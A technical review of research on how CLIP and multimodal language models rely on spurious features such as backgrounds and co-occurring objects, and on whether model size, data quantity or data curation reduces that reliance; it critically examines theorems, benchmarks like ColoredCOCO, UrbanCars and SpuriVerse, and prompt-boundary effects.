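Wang and colleagues, who built CounterAnimal, used the same simplification to prove that CLIP can rely heavily on a spurious feature. In their Theorem 1 there are two classes, $y = \pm 1$. The core feature has mean $y$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$. The spurious feature has mean $\mu_s a$ and variance $\sigma_s^2$, where $a = \pm 1$ agrees with $y$ in a share $p$ of the training pairs. On conflicting images, where $a \neq y$, the zero-shot error is at least

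$$1 - \Phi(\kappa_1), \qquad \kappa_1 = \frac{\sigma_c^2 + 2 - 2\mu_s p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2 + (2\mu_s p - 1)^2\sigma_s^2}}$$

apart from a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. Here $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. The numerator is the average margin by which the object outweighs the background, and the denominator is the spread of that margin.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The correlation must be almost perfect, with $p$ approaching 1. The background's signal must be stronger than the object's, with $\mu_s \ge (\sigma_c^2+2)/2$, while the core feature's mean has magnitude 1. The background must also vary less than the object, and the inputs must have at least about as many dimensions as there are training examples.

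With $\sigma_c^2 = 1$, $\mu_s = 2$, $\sigma_s = 0.5$ and $p$ close to 1, the numerator is $1 + 2 - 4 = -1$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{4 + 2.25} = 2.5$. So $\kappa_1 = -0.4$, and the model misclassifies at least about 65% of images whose background conflicts with the label. When the background agrees with the label, a companion formula gives at least 98% accuracy.

The proof appears to contain two slips. With the features defined above, the covariance between the background and the object is $\mu_s(2p-1)$, not $2\mu_s p - 1$, and the mean of the background in a conflicting image has magnitude $\mu_s$, not 1. Correcting both strengthens the result, since the error in the example rises to about 81%.

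Xue and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion because they used a weaker background, setting $\mu_s = 1$ so that the two signals are equally strong on average. The same formula then gives about 69% accuracy on conflicting images when $\sigma_c = 1$ and the background hardly varies. A supervised linear classifier trained on the same kind of data gets at most a third of these images right.

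Wang and colleagues present their theorem as evidence that CLIP's objective offers no extra robustness, but the theorem includes no supervised model for comparison. Together, the two results show that contrastive training resists a moderately strong background but fails when the background is strong enough. Neither result can show how strong real backgrounds are.

### What detailed captions add

In Xue and colleagues' analysis, contrastive training has two advantages over training on labels, and both depend on the captions. The first comes from differences within a class. A supervised classifier only has to separate cows from other things, so plain green grass is a more dependable cue than cows of many shapes and colours. A contrastive model also has to match a photograph of a brown cow to "a brown cow" rather than "a black cow", and grass doesn't help with that, so training gives more weight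 to the features of the cow.

This advantage disappears if captions just say "cow" and never describe how individual cows differ. With $\sigma_c = 1$ and $p$ close to 1 in the formula, accuracy on conflicting images then falls from 69% to 50%. Describing variation in the grass makes no difference.

The other advantage is that captions can mention things besides the main subject of a picture. If most pictures of trees show green leaves, a supervised classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. But a picture of a wolf may have a bare tree behind it, and a caption that mentions the tree helps the model separate trees from the color green. Xue and colleagues give an example with a spurious feature ten times as strong as the core feature, in which supervised training gets at most 60% accuracy and contrastive training can reach 100%.

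However, this takes many classes and thorough captions. When incidental features are a third as strong as they are in their own class, the theorem requires more than 3,584 classes, even if captions mention everything. With 10,000 classes, captions would have to mention each incidental feature about 36% of the time. Below that, accuracy is at most 50%.

Xue and colleagues tested the claim about variation on handwritten digits. They put 99.5% of the digits from 0 to 4 on shades of blue and 99.5% of those from 5 to 9 on shades of red, then shuffled the colours at test time. Contrastive training did better than supervised training when the simulated captions named the exact digit. Much of that benefit disappeared when the captions gave only the digit's class, and naming the exact shade made little difference.

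They also trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using two collections of captioned photographs. At a given accuracy on ordinary images, the networks trained on captions did better than supervised networks on six altered versions of ImageNet, and replacing the captions with labels alone reduced this robustness. These results suggest that captions improve robustness in general, but the tests don't isolate a spurious feature as the tests with digits do.

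### ColoredCOCO

Wang and colleagues tested their theorem by fine-tuning CLIP on ColoredCOCO, which has nine classes of objects on coloured backgrounds. In the training set, 80% of the images in each class have that class's own background colour, and the rest have other colours. In the shifted test set, the objects appear on other classes' background colours. They fine-tuned CLIP with the contrastive loss, using captions that named either the object alone or both the object and its background colour. For comparison, they fine-tuned the image encoder with ordinary supervised training.

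| Model and training | Accuracy, usual colours | Accuracy, shifted colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, zero-shot | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| ResNet-50, captions name the object | 95.7% | 0.8% |
| ResNet-50, captions name object and colour | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 94.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| ViT-B/16, captions name the object | 97.9% | 21.0% |
| ViT-B/16, captions name object and colour | 97.1% | 1.7% |
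| ViT-B/16, supervised | 94.8% | 1.3% |

Guessing would give 11% accuracy, so most of the fine-tuned models did worse than chance. They could probably still recognise the objects, because colour alone would give little more than 80% accuracy on the usual colours, but they probably followed the colour whenever it pointed to another class.

The contrastive loss did not reliably protect against spurious features, and naming the colour in the caption didn't help. But the captions never described how objects of the same class differed from one another, the kind of detail that matters most in Xue and colleagues' account. Wang and colleagues also tested coloured digits with a perfect encoding of each caption, and contrastive training still did no better than supervised training.

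ColoredCOCO tests bias in fine-tuning data, as do the tinted images of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. The zero-shot models lost less than 2 points, since web captions don't link these objects to these colours. Researchers need to compare CLIP's errors with the captions it trained on to find out what it learns from the web.

### Pointwise mutual information

Qu and Xie made that comparison with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words share a caption than chance predicts:

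$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \ln\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose "dog" appears in 10,000 of a million captions, and "leash" and "violin" appear in 2,000 each. By chance, "dog" would share $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.002 = 20$ captions with each of the other two words. If it shares 400 with "leash", the PMI is $\ln(400/20) = 3.0$. If it shares 2 with "violin", the PMI is $\ln(2/20) = -2.3$. Since "leash" and "violin" are equally common, the difference in PMI comes only from how often each appears with "dog".

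Researchers counted how often pairs of words, drawn from a set of 21,718, appeared together in LAION-400M captions. They then chose 200,000 pairs in which one word names an ImageNet category, such as "spaniel", and the other names something else that a picture can show. A language model wrote a caption for each pair, and an image generator drew it. A CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M then had to identify the ImageNet category in each image.

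Accuracy rose almost linearly with PMI ($r = 0.97$) and was 14 points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. A correlation that high must be for accuracy averaged over many images with similar PMI, because a single answer is either right or wrong. The 14-point gap is a better measure of the trend's size than the correlation, which shows that the trend is very regular.

Larger models did only slightly better. Among four CLIP models trained on the same 400 million image-text pairs, the gap fell from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest.

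Qu and Xie acknowledge that the image generator is a weakness of this test. It also learned from a particular collection of images, so it may draw a spaniel less well next to an unusual object. They therefore repeated the test on real ImageNet photographs, pasting in a small picture of a second object that took up at most 10% of the image. The correlation was weaker, at $r = 0.75$, but unlikely objects still lowered accuracy by up to 10 points. The photograph of the main object stayed the same, so bad drawing can't explain the result.

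Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs reduced the gap on new edited photographs from 10 points to 1. But on the generated images, PMI and accuracy were about as strongly linked as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. The model had probably learned to ignore pasted objects without becoming less dependent on context in general.

### Combinations that CLIP has never seen

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found that CLIP usually succeeds on combinations of objects that are missing from its training data, which suggests that it can recognise objects without familiar pairings. They used two standard tests in which a model has to find the photograph that matches a caption, or the caption that matches a photograph. For each CLIP model, they selected the test examples whose objects had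 each appeared in its pretraining data, but never all together.

When searching for photographs, the models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. When searching for captions, they did slightly worse. The best predictor of success was how common the individual objects were, which Wiedemer and colleagues summarised with the geometric mean of their frequencies:

$$f_{\text{avg}} = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{n} f(o_k)\Big)^{1/n}$$

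If one object appears in a million training pairs and another in 100, the geometric mean of the two counts is 10,000, far below the ordinary average of about 500,000. A single rare object therefore greatly lowers the predicted performance. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns to represent each object independently and can recombine them freely.

The test is too lenient to support such a broad conclusion. A photograph with five objects counts as new if the five never all appeared together, even if every pair of them did. By this standard, 89 to 98% of the examples in the caption search were new. The models also got credit for ranking the right match in their top ten, which may only require recognising two or three of the objects. Qu and Xie's models, by contrast, had to name one particular object in a picture where the only other clue was often misleading.

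The two findings are compatible if CLIP represents objects well enough to recognise them in new combinations but also adjusts its answer according to what is nearby. That adjustment would account for a gap of about 14 points between the most and least likely pairs, but it wouldn't make new combinations unrecognisable.

### Context effects without captions

Such associations also come from sources other than captions. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of vision model on COCO, a dataset of natural photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. For each kind, they used a normalised version of PMI to find the 20% of other kinds that appear with it most often and the 20% that appear with it least often. They then compared the models' accuracy on photographs of objects with typical and atypical companions.

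CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 9.5 points lower when objects appeared with atypical companions, and a model of the same size trained on LAION-2B scored 11.0 points lower. But a linear probe on DINOv3, which was trained without captions, also lost 8.6 points, and object detectors lost between 5.4 and 9.5. The probe and some of the detectors were trained on COCO, so they could have learned its pairings directly. The model families also use different accuracy measures, so the figures don't show which relies on context most.

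Gairola and colleagues used generated scenes to test whether objects are simply harder to see in unusual combinations. People named the main object 97.3% of the time in scenes that combine objects never seen together in COCO's training set, compared with 98.3% when it appeared alone. A fine-tuned DINOv3 model's accuracy fell from 98.0% for objects alone to 67.0% for the combinations. The test used 100 scenes of each type from an early version of the benchmark, but poorly generated images are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

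Pasting objects into the training images worked better here than in Qu and Xie's experiment, though mostly on generated scenes. An existing pasting method raised the DINOv3 model's score on never-paired objects from 62.6 to 95.0. On natural photographs, it narrowed the score gap between objects with typical and atypical companions only from 5.5 to 4.1 points. Deliberately pasting unlikely objects improved these figures slightly, to 96.1 and 3.9.

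### From CLIP to multimodal language models

Many chatbots that accept pictures combine an image encoder with a language model. LLaVA, a widely used open design, uses CLIP's image encoder and adds a trained connector that converts image features into inputs for the language model. On CounterAnimal, LLaVA-1.5 was 10 points less accurate on the hard photographs than on the easy ones, even though Wang and colleagues gave it only 20 names to choose from.

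Qu and Xie trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 with a LAION-400M encoder and calculated the average PMI of the words in each test question and its answer. Accuracy on open-ended questions was 15 points higher at the top of the PMI range than at the bottom, both for general questions and for those about text in the picture. With the standard LLaVA-1.5, which uses OpenAI's encoder, the gaps were 13 and 10 points, respectively. Replacing the smallest LAION-400M encoder with the largest reduced the gap on general questions from 15.8 to 14.0 points, but across the different tests the gap did not change steadily with encoder size.

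Some of this may come from the language model rather than the encoder. A language model can guess, without using the image, that someone on a beach is holding a surfboard, and such guesses are right more often when the words commonly go together. Qu and Xie also report that LLaVA tends to answer "yes" when a question contains words that often share captions, whatever the image shows. But they measured this only on questions where "yes" was correct, so better recognition could explain the result equally well.

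A test for false "yes" answers needs pictures that contain the cue but not the object. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) found such pictures automatically. GPT-4 listed things that often appear near an object, such as a feeder near a bird, and an object detector ranked photographs by how clearly they showed each one. The researchers then asked several models whether the object was present. The results below are for COCO and include Qwen3.5, a 2026 model that they added in an updated version.

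| Model | Object present, with cue | Object present, no cue | Object absent, with cue | Object absent, no cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Each figure is the share of "yes" answers, so the first two columns show correct answers and the last two show errors. A cue makes every model more likely to report an object, whether or not the object is there. The gaps are probably too large, since the researchers used the cue with the largest gap for each object and model. For the same reason, the table can't be used to rank the models. Qwen3.5 has smaller gaps than Qwen2-VL here but larger ones on a set of ImageNet classes.

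Hosseini and colleagues looked for the source of the bias by fitting simple classifiers to the output of the image encoder alone. These classifiers had a recognition gap of about 6 points, similar to the complete Qwen2-VL on the same dataset. This suggests that much of the bias is present before the language model is involved, although the classifiers may have learned some of it from their own training images. Telling the models which cue to ignore didn't reliably help.

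### SpuriVerse and newer tests

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from model mistakes instead of a list of objects. They collected 11,225 multiple-choice picture questions that GPT-4o answered incorrectly, and used GPT-4o and human reviewers to find errors caused by a misleading cue. In one example, an umbrella suggests rain although the sun is shining. For each of these errors, they generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 percentage points.

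They tested 15 models on the original pictures, the generated pictures with the cue, and ordinary questions from the same sources. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with cue | Ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
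| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than chance on the original pictures. GPT-4o's score means little, because its errors determined which pictures were included. The other models' scores are more informative, because they show that different companies' models make many of the same mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test, but no model got much more than half the answers right on those either.

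Larger models had no clear advantage. The 90-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 11-billion one on both sets of pictures with misleading cues, although it did better on ordinary questions. The difference on the original pictures was only eight questions. Some of the 124 cases, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, are also not spurious correlations in the usual sense.

Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still close to chance. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL 7B on generated pictures produced a larger gain, from 35.2% to 78.4% on cues not included in training, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to attend more to the whole scene. It could also have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which would explain why it did worse when that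 answer was right.

Tests published later in 2026 include somewhat newer models. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports low accuracy on objects that break the usual pairings, for models up to GPT-4.1. In a case study from *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro reported a teddy bear in a picture of a bedroom that had none, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered "no". This one picture shows that a model far more capable than the original CLIP can still make this error, but not that larger models are more prone to it.

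## Parameters, data quantity or data quality: which kind of scale helps

Model size, data quantity and data quality tend to rise together, so comparing two models rarely shows which of the three matters. Sarridis and colleagues tried to separate them by running zero-shot tests on 194 public vision-language models, which between them used 24 pretraining datasets. The models came from OpenCLIP, an open-source collection of CLIP and related models.

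Each model got three scores. ImageNet accuracy measures general recognition ability. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) on CelebA tests reliance on one spurious feature, gender, and WGA on UrbanCars tests reliance on two at once, the background and the object beside the car.

### Rank correlations across 194 models

The main results are rank correlations (Spearman's $\rho$), which measure how closely the order of the models by size matches their order by score. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks, and no two of the $n$ models are tied, then

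$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. Four of the models, all trained on LAION-2B, serve as an example.

| Model, smallest to largest | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.2% | 83.3% | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.9% | 84.4% | 48.8% |
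| ViT-g/14 | 77.5% | 78.9% | 70.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 80.1% | 87.6% | 78.4% |

The models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by size. They rank 1, 3, 2, 4 by ImageNet accuracy, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. They rank 3, 1, 2, 4 by UrbanCars WGA, which gives a sum of 6 and a $\rho$ of 0.4. Because $\rho$ depends only on rank order, the 24-point fall from ViT-L to ViT-H affects it no more than a smaller fall that left the ranks the same.

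Across all 194 models, Sarridis and colleagues found these correlations:

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the pretraining set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Parameter count correlates well with ImageNet accuracy but hardly at all with UrbanCars WGA. The correlation with data size falls much less between the two benchmarks. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor predictor of UrbanCars WGA, with a correlation of 0.27. For example, three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% have UrbanCars WGAs of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

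The 194 models are not all independent. An older copy of OpenCLIP's model list includes some weights under two names and lists two late stages of the same training run as separate models. The tests therefore probably overstate statistical significance, though this matters little for a correlation that is already close to zero.

### Matched comparisons of model size

A correlation across all the models mixes the effect of size with the effects of everything else that differs between small and large models. In OpenCLIP's list, for example, the models trained on the two smallest sets from CommonPool, a collection of web images and captions, are all small ViT-B/32 models. They do badly on all three tests, which makes small models look worse than their size alone would.

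Sarridis and colleagues therefore selected 11 groups of models that share a model family, pretraining set, image resolution and patch size, and differ only in network size. A consistent change within a group is much stronger evidence about the effect of size. They compared every pair of sizes in each group, including L to bigG as well as L to H and H to bigG, for a total of 26 comparisons.

| | Average change with the larger model | Larger model better | Larger model worse |
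| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet accuracy | +2.63 points | 25 | 1 |
| CelebA WGA | −0.56 points | 10 | 16 |
| UrbanCars WGA | −4.22 points | 12 | 13 |

One UrbanCars comparison was a tie. The evidence is weak for Sarridis and colleagues' conclusion that larger models do worse on UrbanCars. The 26 changes range from −48.0 to +35.2 points, with a standard deviation of about 24, so an average of −4.22 could easily be chance. The CelebA loss is even smaller, at 0.56 points, which is one photograph out of 180 if blond men are the worst group, as they usually are.

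The negative average on UrbanCars also comes entirely from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, which use Google's WebLI data. Their nine comparisons average −14.9 points, while the other 17 average +1.5. In all five SigLIP groups the L model did worse than the B model, by 10 to 48 points. But all five groups use the same pretraining data, so this result may be peculiar to these models and is weak evidence about size in general.

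Sampling error can't explain such large swings. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the UrbanCars test set has 1,000 images, which is 125 per group if the eight groups are equal in size. At 60% accuracy, the standard error for a group of 125 is about 4.4 points. ViT-H/14 therefore does much worse than ViT-L/14 on at least one group of these images. Yet Wang and colleagues found that ViT-H/14 had the smaller drop of the two on CounterAnimal.

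### Curated and unfiltered data

Sarridis and colleagues found that pretraining data predicted worst-group accuracy better than model size did. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, average 78.7% on UrbanCars, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which is similar in size, average 54.1%. The researchers describe CommonCrawl-2.5B as unfiltered and attribute the whole gap of about 25 points to curation.

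CommonCrawl-2.5B is probably curated too. MetaCLIP's weights are the only ones in the older OpenCLIP list that were trained on 2.5 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2024) built MetaCLIP's dataset to reproduce OpenAI's selection method. They kept only captions that contained at least one of 500,000 words and phrases, then limited how many pairs each word or phrase could contribute. Before this limit, one pool had 54 million captions with the word "photo". A limit of 20,000 pairs each keeps such common words from dominating the dataset.

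The accuracies fit this identification. Xu and colleagues report 79.2%, 80.5% and 82.1% on ImageNet for their L, H and bigG models trained on 2.5 billion pairs. Sarridis and colleagues' CommonCrawl-2.5B models of the same sizes score about a point lower, at 77.9%, 79.5% and 80.9%. Sarridis and colleagues' ViT-B/32 scores 66.2%, whereas the ViT-B/32 that Xu and colleagues trained on raw web data scored only 54.1% to 57.4%. So the 25-point gap is probably a difference between two curated datasets.

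The models trained on DFNDR-2B also differ in other ways. The dataset combines filtering with "reinforcement", so these models also learn from synthetic captions and the outputs of stronger models. Most of them seem to be from one family, MobileCLIP2, whose average UrbanCars WGA is 80.1%. The effects of other datasets are also hard to separate from those of model family. The averages for MetaCLIP-5.4B are identical to those for the PE family on all three tests, presumably because they describe the same five models.

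Less extreme comparisons show little benefit from filtering on UrbanCars. DFN-2B, which is filtered but not reinforced, averages 62.8%, and the loosely filtered LAION-2B averages 62.2%. DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B both average 62.0%, although the DataComp models are 23 points better on ImageNet and 28 points better on CelebA. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool as an unfiltered pool drawn from Common Crawl, but five of the six models at this scale in the older OpenCLIP list used a filtered version of it. Most of the DataComp models also trained for much longer. It is odd that they do no better on UrbanCars despite the extra training and their large leads on the other two tests.

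Xu and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on data quality, though they measured only ImageNet accuracy. They trained the same ViT-B/32 architecture on different datasets, using 12.8 billion pairs each time and repeating data where necessary.

| Pretraining data | Pairs | ImageNet accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw web data, all languages | 1.1 billion | 54.1% |
| Raw web data, English only | 400 million | 57.4% |
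| Captions matched to the list | 400 million | 60.8% |
| Captions matched and balanced | 400 million | 65.5% |

Here the largest dataset gave the worst model, and balancing added almost 5 points without changing the number of pairs. We don't know whether balancing reduces reliance on spurious features. It limits how often a word appears, but "polar bear" can still appear mostly with pictures of snow.

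### More data for the same network

Sarridis and colleagues' patch-size comparisons also let us compare datasets at a single network size. The table shows UrbanCars WGA for ViT-B models with small and large patches.

| Pretraining data | 16-pixel patches | 32-pixel patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI-400M | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| LAION-400M | 66.4% | 52.0% |
| LAION-2B | 67.2% | 66.0% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 71.2% | 54.4% |
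| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 70.8% | 69.2% |
| DataComp-1B | 61.2% | 70.4% |
| WebLI-10B (SigLIP 2) | 80.4% | 79.2% |

With 32-pixel patches, moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B adds 14.0 points, and moving from MetaCLIP-400M to CommonCrawl-2.5B adds 14.8. With 16-pixel patches, the same changes make almost no difference (+0.8 and −0.4). More data may help mainly when the patches are large, though two pairs of datasets are too few to establish this.

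The choice of source matters at least as much. Results from the three sets of 400 million pairs differ by 20 points with small patches and almost 25 with large ones. OpenAI's data gives the worst results, even though MetaCLIP roughly imitates OpenAI's selection method.

The correlation of 0.41 between data size and UrbanCars WGA depends partly on some very weak models. Those trained on 13 million CommonPool pairs average 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on UrbanCars. Among the 16 datasets in Sarridis and colleagues' list with at least 400 million pairs, the rank correlation between dataset size and average UrbanCars WGA is still about 0.38, but with so few datasets this could be due to chance. Models trained on the largest dataset, with 12.8 billion CommonPool pairs, average 60.8% WGA on UrbanCars, about the same as those trained on LAION-400M.

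### Patch size, resolution and conflicting cues

Increasing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowered UrbanCars WGA in six of the seven pairs, and by 6.8 points on average over all seven. Three of the six drops were under 2 points, a difference of one or two images, and the other three were between 14 and 22 points. The exception was DataComp, where the model with larger patches scored 9.2 points higher and also did better on ImageNet, which is unusual. This is probably because the older OpenCLIP list includes two DataComp versions of ViT-B/16, one of which trained on far less data, and the published figure seems to average them. On CelebA, larger patches made little difference and if anything helped slightly, perhaps because a face fills most of the picture.

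Higher resolution raised UrbanCars WGA by an average of 3.39 points over 25 comparisons, but individual results were again erratic. For a ViT-H/14 trained on MetaCLIP2 data, increasing the image width from 224 to 378 pixels raised WGA from 46.1% to 76.8%. For the ViT-bigG/14 trained on the same data, the same change lowered WGA from 52.0% to 31.2%. The larger network therefore scored higher than the smaller one at 224 pixels but much lower at 378.

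Sarridis and colleagues also divided the UrbanCars images by which cues conflict with the car, and calculated separate correlations for each set.

| UrbanCars images | Correlation with parameters | Correlation with data size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cues match the car | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background conflicts | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Second object conflicts | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both conflict | 0.16 | 0.54 |

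They conclude that larger models get better at exploiting context, which helps when the context matches and is unreliable when it doesn't. The weakening trend supports this, but all four correlations are positive, so larger models tend to do slightly better even when both cues are misleading. A second object, such as a cow beside a sedan, does the most to weaken the benefit of size, while a conflicting background alone barely weakens it.

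Oddly, every correlation with parameters in this table is higher than the 0.05 for overall WGA. This may be because each row appears to combine urban and country cars. A model that calls too many cars "country" gains accuracy on country cars and loses it on urban ones. The gain and loss partly cancel out in a combined figure, but WGA reflects only the loss.

### A badly placed boundary between two prompts

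A zero-shot classifier for UrbanCars compares the image with texts for urban and country cars. In the simplest case, with one text per class, it calculates

$$m(x) = \text{sim}(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_{\text{urban}})) - \text{sim}(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_{\text{country}}))$$

and labels the car urban if $m(x)$ is above zero. No labelled images are used to set this boundary. If photographs of cars in general happen to lie closer to "a photo of a truck car" than to "a photo of a sedan car", every score is too low, and the model misclassifies many urban cars whatever is behind them.

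An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison. Suppose the scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A small model has its boundary in the right place. A large model distinguishes the cars better and is half as sensitive to the background, but all its scores are 1.25 too low.

| Group | Small model, average score | Small model, accuracy | Large model, average score | Large model, accuracy | Large model, boundary moved to −1.25 |
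| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urban car, urban scene | 1.5 | 93.3% | 0.5 | 69.1% | 96.0% |
| Urban car, rural scene | 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.0 | 50.0% | 89.4% |
| Country car, rural scene | −1.5 | 93.3% | −3.0 | 99.9% | 96.0% |
| Country car, urban scene | −0.5 | 69.1% | −2.5 | 99.4% | 89.4% |
| WGA | | 69.1% | | 50.0% | 89.4% |

The large model's worst-group accuracy (WGA) is 19 points lower than the small model's. But changing the background moves the large model's score by only 0.5, compared with 1.0 for the small model, and with a better decision boundary the large model would be 20 points ahead.

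Results with different prompts suggest that real models have this problem. In *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), CLIP ViT-L/14 has a CelebA WGA of 27.0% with prompts that name only the class and 66.9% with prompts that also describe the group. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%. *Clarify* (2024) cites a WGA of 74.3% from another study for the same type of model, also with class-only prompts. The 47-point gap between the two class-only results is far larger than any effect of model size on CelebA in the matched comparisons.

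The choice of prompts can also change conclusions about model size. With the class prompts in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, ViT-L/14 gets 26.5% on Waterbirds and the smaller ResNet-50 gets 54.2%, which makes the larger model look far more dependent on the background. But Rubinstein and colleagues measured 83.6% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on the same benchmark before removing any backgrounds. The backgrounds were presumably equally misleading in both studies, so the prompts or other test settings must account for most of the difference.

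Other researchers have raised WGA without changing the model. *SAGE* (2025) chooses among prompt templates for each of several CLIP-type models. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) trains small adapters on top of fixed embeddings, and suggests that the embeddings may contain the necessary information even when zero-shot results are poor.

Sarridis and colleagues checked their results with the 80 templates normally used for ImageNet. The correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars WGA rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation for data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. A correlation of 0.19 would be unlikely to arise by chance among 194 independent models, so the claim that parameter count has no relation to UrbanCars WGA depends on the original prompts. Even with the new templates, parameter count was a much weaker predictor on UrbanCars than on CelebA (0.49)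 or ImageNet (0.68). Averaging over many templates doesn't guarantee a well-placed boundary, however, because the class names stay the same.

Sarridis and colleagues report accuracy only for the worst group. The steep fall for ViT-H/14 could come from a stronger response to the background, a shifted decision boundary or both. Separate accuracies for urban and country cars would help to show which models have a badly placed boundary.

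UrbanCars images are also composites, unlike most web photographs, and networks may differ in how they handle them for reasons unrelated to spurious features. The weak effect of size on UrbanCars may therefore not carry over to ordinary photographs.

### Separating true images from distractors

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, used a test that doesn't need a boundary and found that larger CLIP models did better. They first looked for pictures that CLIP wrongly matches to a class name. They split a ViT-B/16's image embeddings into thousands of components, some of which respond to one recognisable kind of picture, and estimated how much each component contributes to the match between an image and a class name. For each class, they then looked for images from other classes that scored highly because a component contributed much more than it normally does for that class.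 People reviewed these cases.

Many of the errors came from language, such as "crane" matching both the bird and the machine. Others came from writing in the picture or from spurious features, such as a distractor showing a feeder without a hummingbird. The tests for spurious features also included 50 cases that other researchers had found in ImageNet.

For each case, Dreyer and colleagues calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the class scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor:

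$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{true}}) > s(x_{\text{distractor}})\big)$$

Adding the same amount to every score does not change this measure. In the invented example above, it is 76% for the small model and 96% for the large one when comparing urban cars on rural scenes with country cars on urban scenes, wherever the boundary is. Prompt wording also mattered much less in this test. Longer class names and extra templates changed the average AUROC for spurious features by at most about 0.005, well within the margin of error.

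The models in this study differ in more than size, however. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 were both trained on DataComp data, but ViT-H/14 was trained on DFN-5B, so its advantage could come from better data. Dreyer and colleagues also found the distractors by looking for errors made by ViT-B/16, which favours the larger models. This method should have helped the smaller ViT-B/32 too, yet they describe larger models as consistently better.

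A higher AUROC doesn't necessarily mean less reliance on the cue, either. The larger models were also better at separating true images from ordinary images of other classes. A model that recognises hummingbirds more confidently will rank them above an empty feeder more often, even if it responds to the feeder as strongly as before.

The two studies also test different situations. The distractors contain a cue without the object, which tests whether the cue alone can look more like the class than the object itself does. In UrbanCars, a car is always present, and one or two cues may point to the wrong type. A larger model could rank a sedan above an empty street and still misclassify a sedan beside a cow.

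Some other disagreements about size also depend on how a test sets the boundary between classes. The linear probes on DINOv2, which improved steadily with size on Waterbirds, learned their boundary from labelled images. CounterAnimal compares accuracy on two backgrounds for the same animal, so a class name that matches too few images lowers both accuracies, and its effect on the comparison partly cancels out. Size helped on CounterAnimal, but in Qu and Xie's similar comparison it only slightly reduced the gap between common and rare word pairs. Agarwal and colleagues directly examined which image regions support a wrong answer and found that the share of errors driven by the background did not fall with size.

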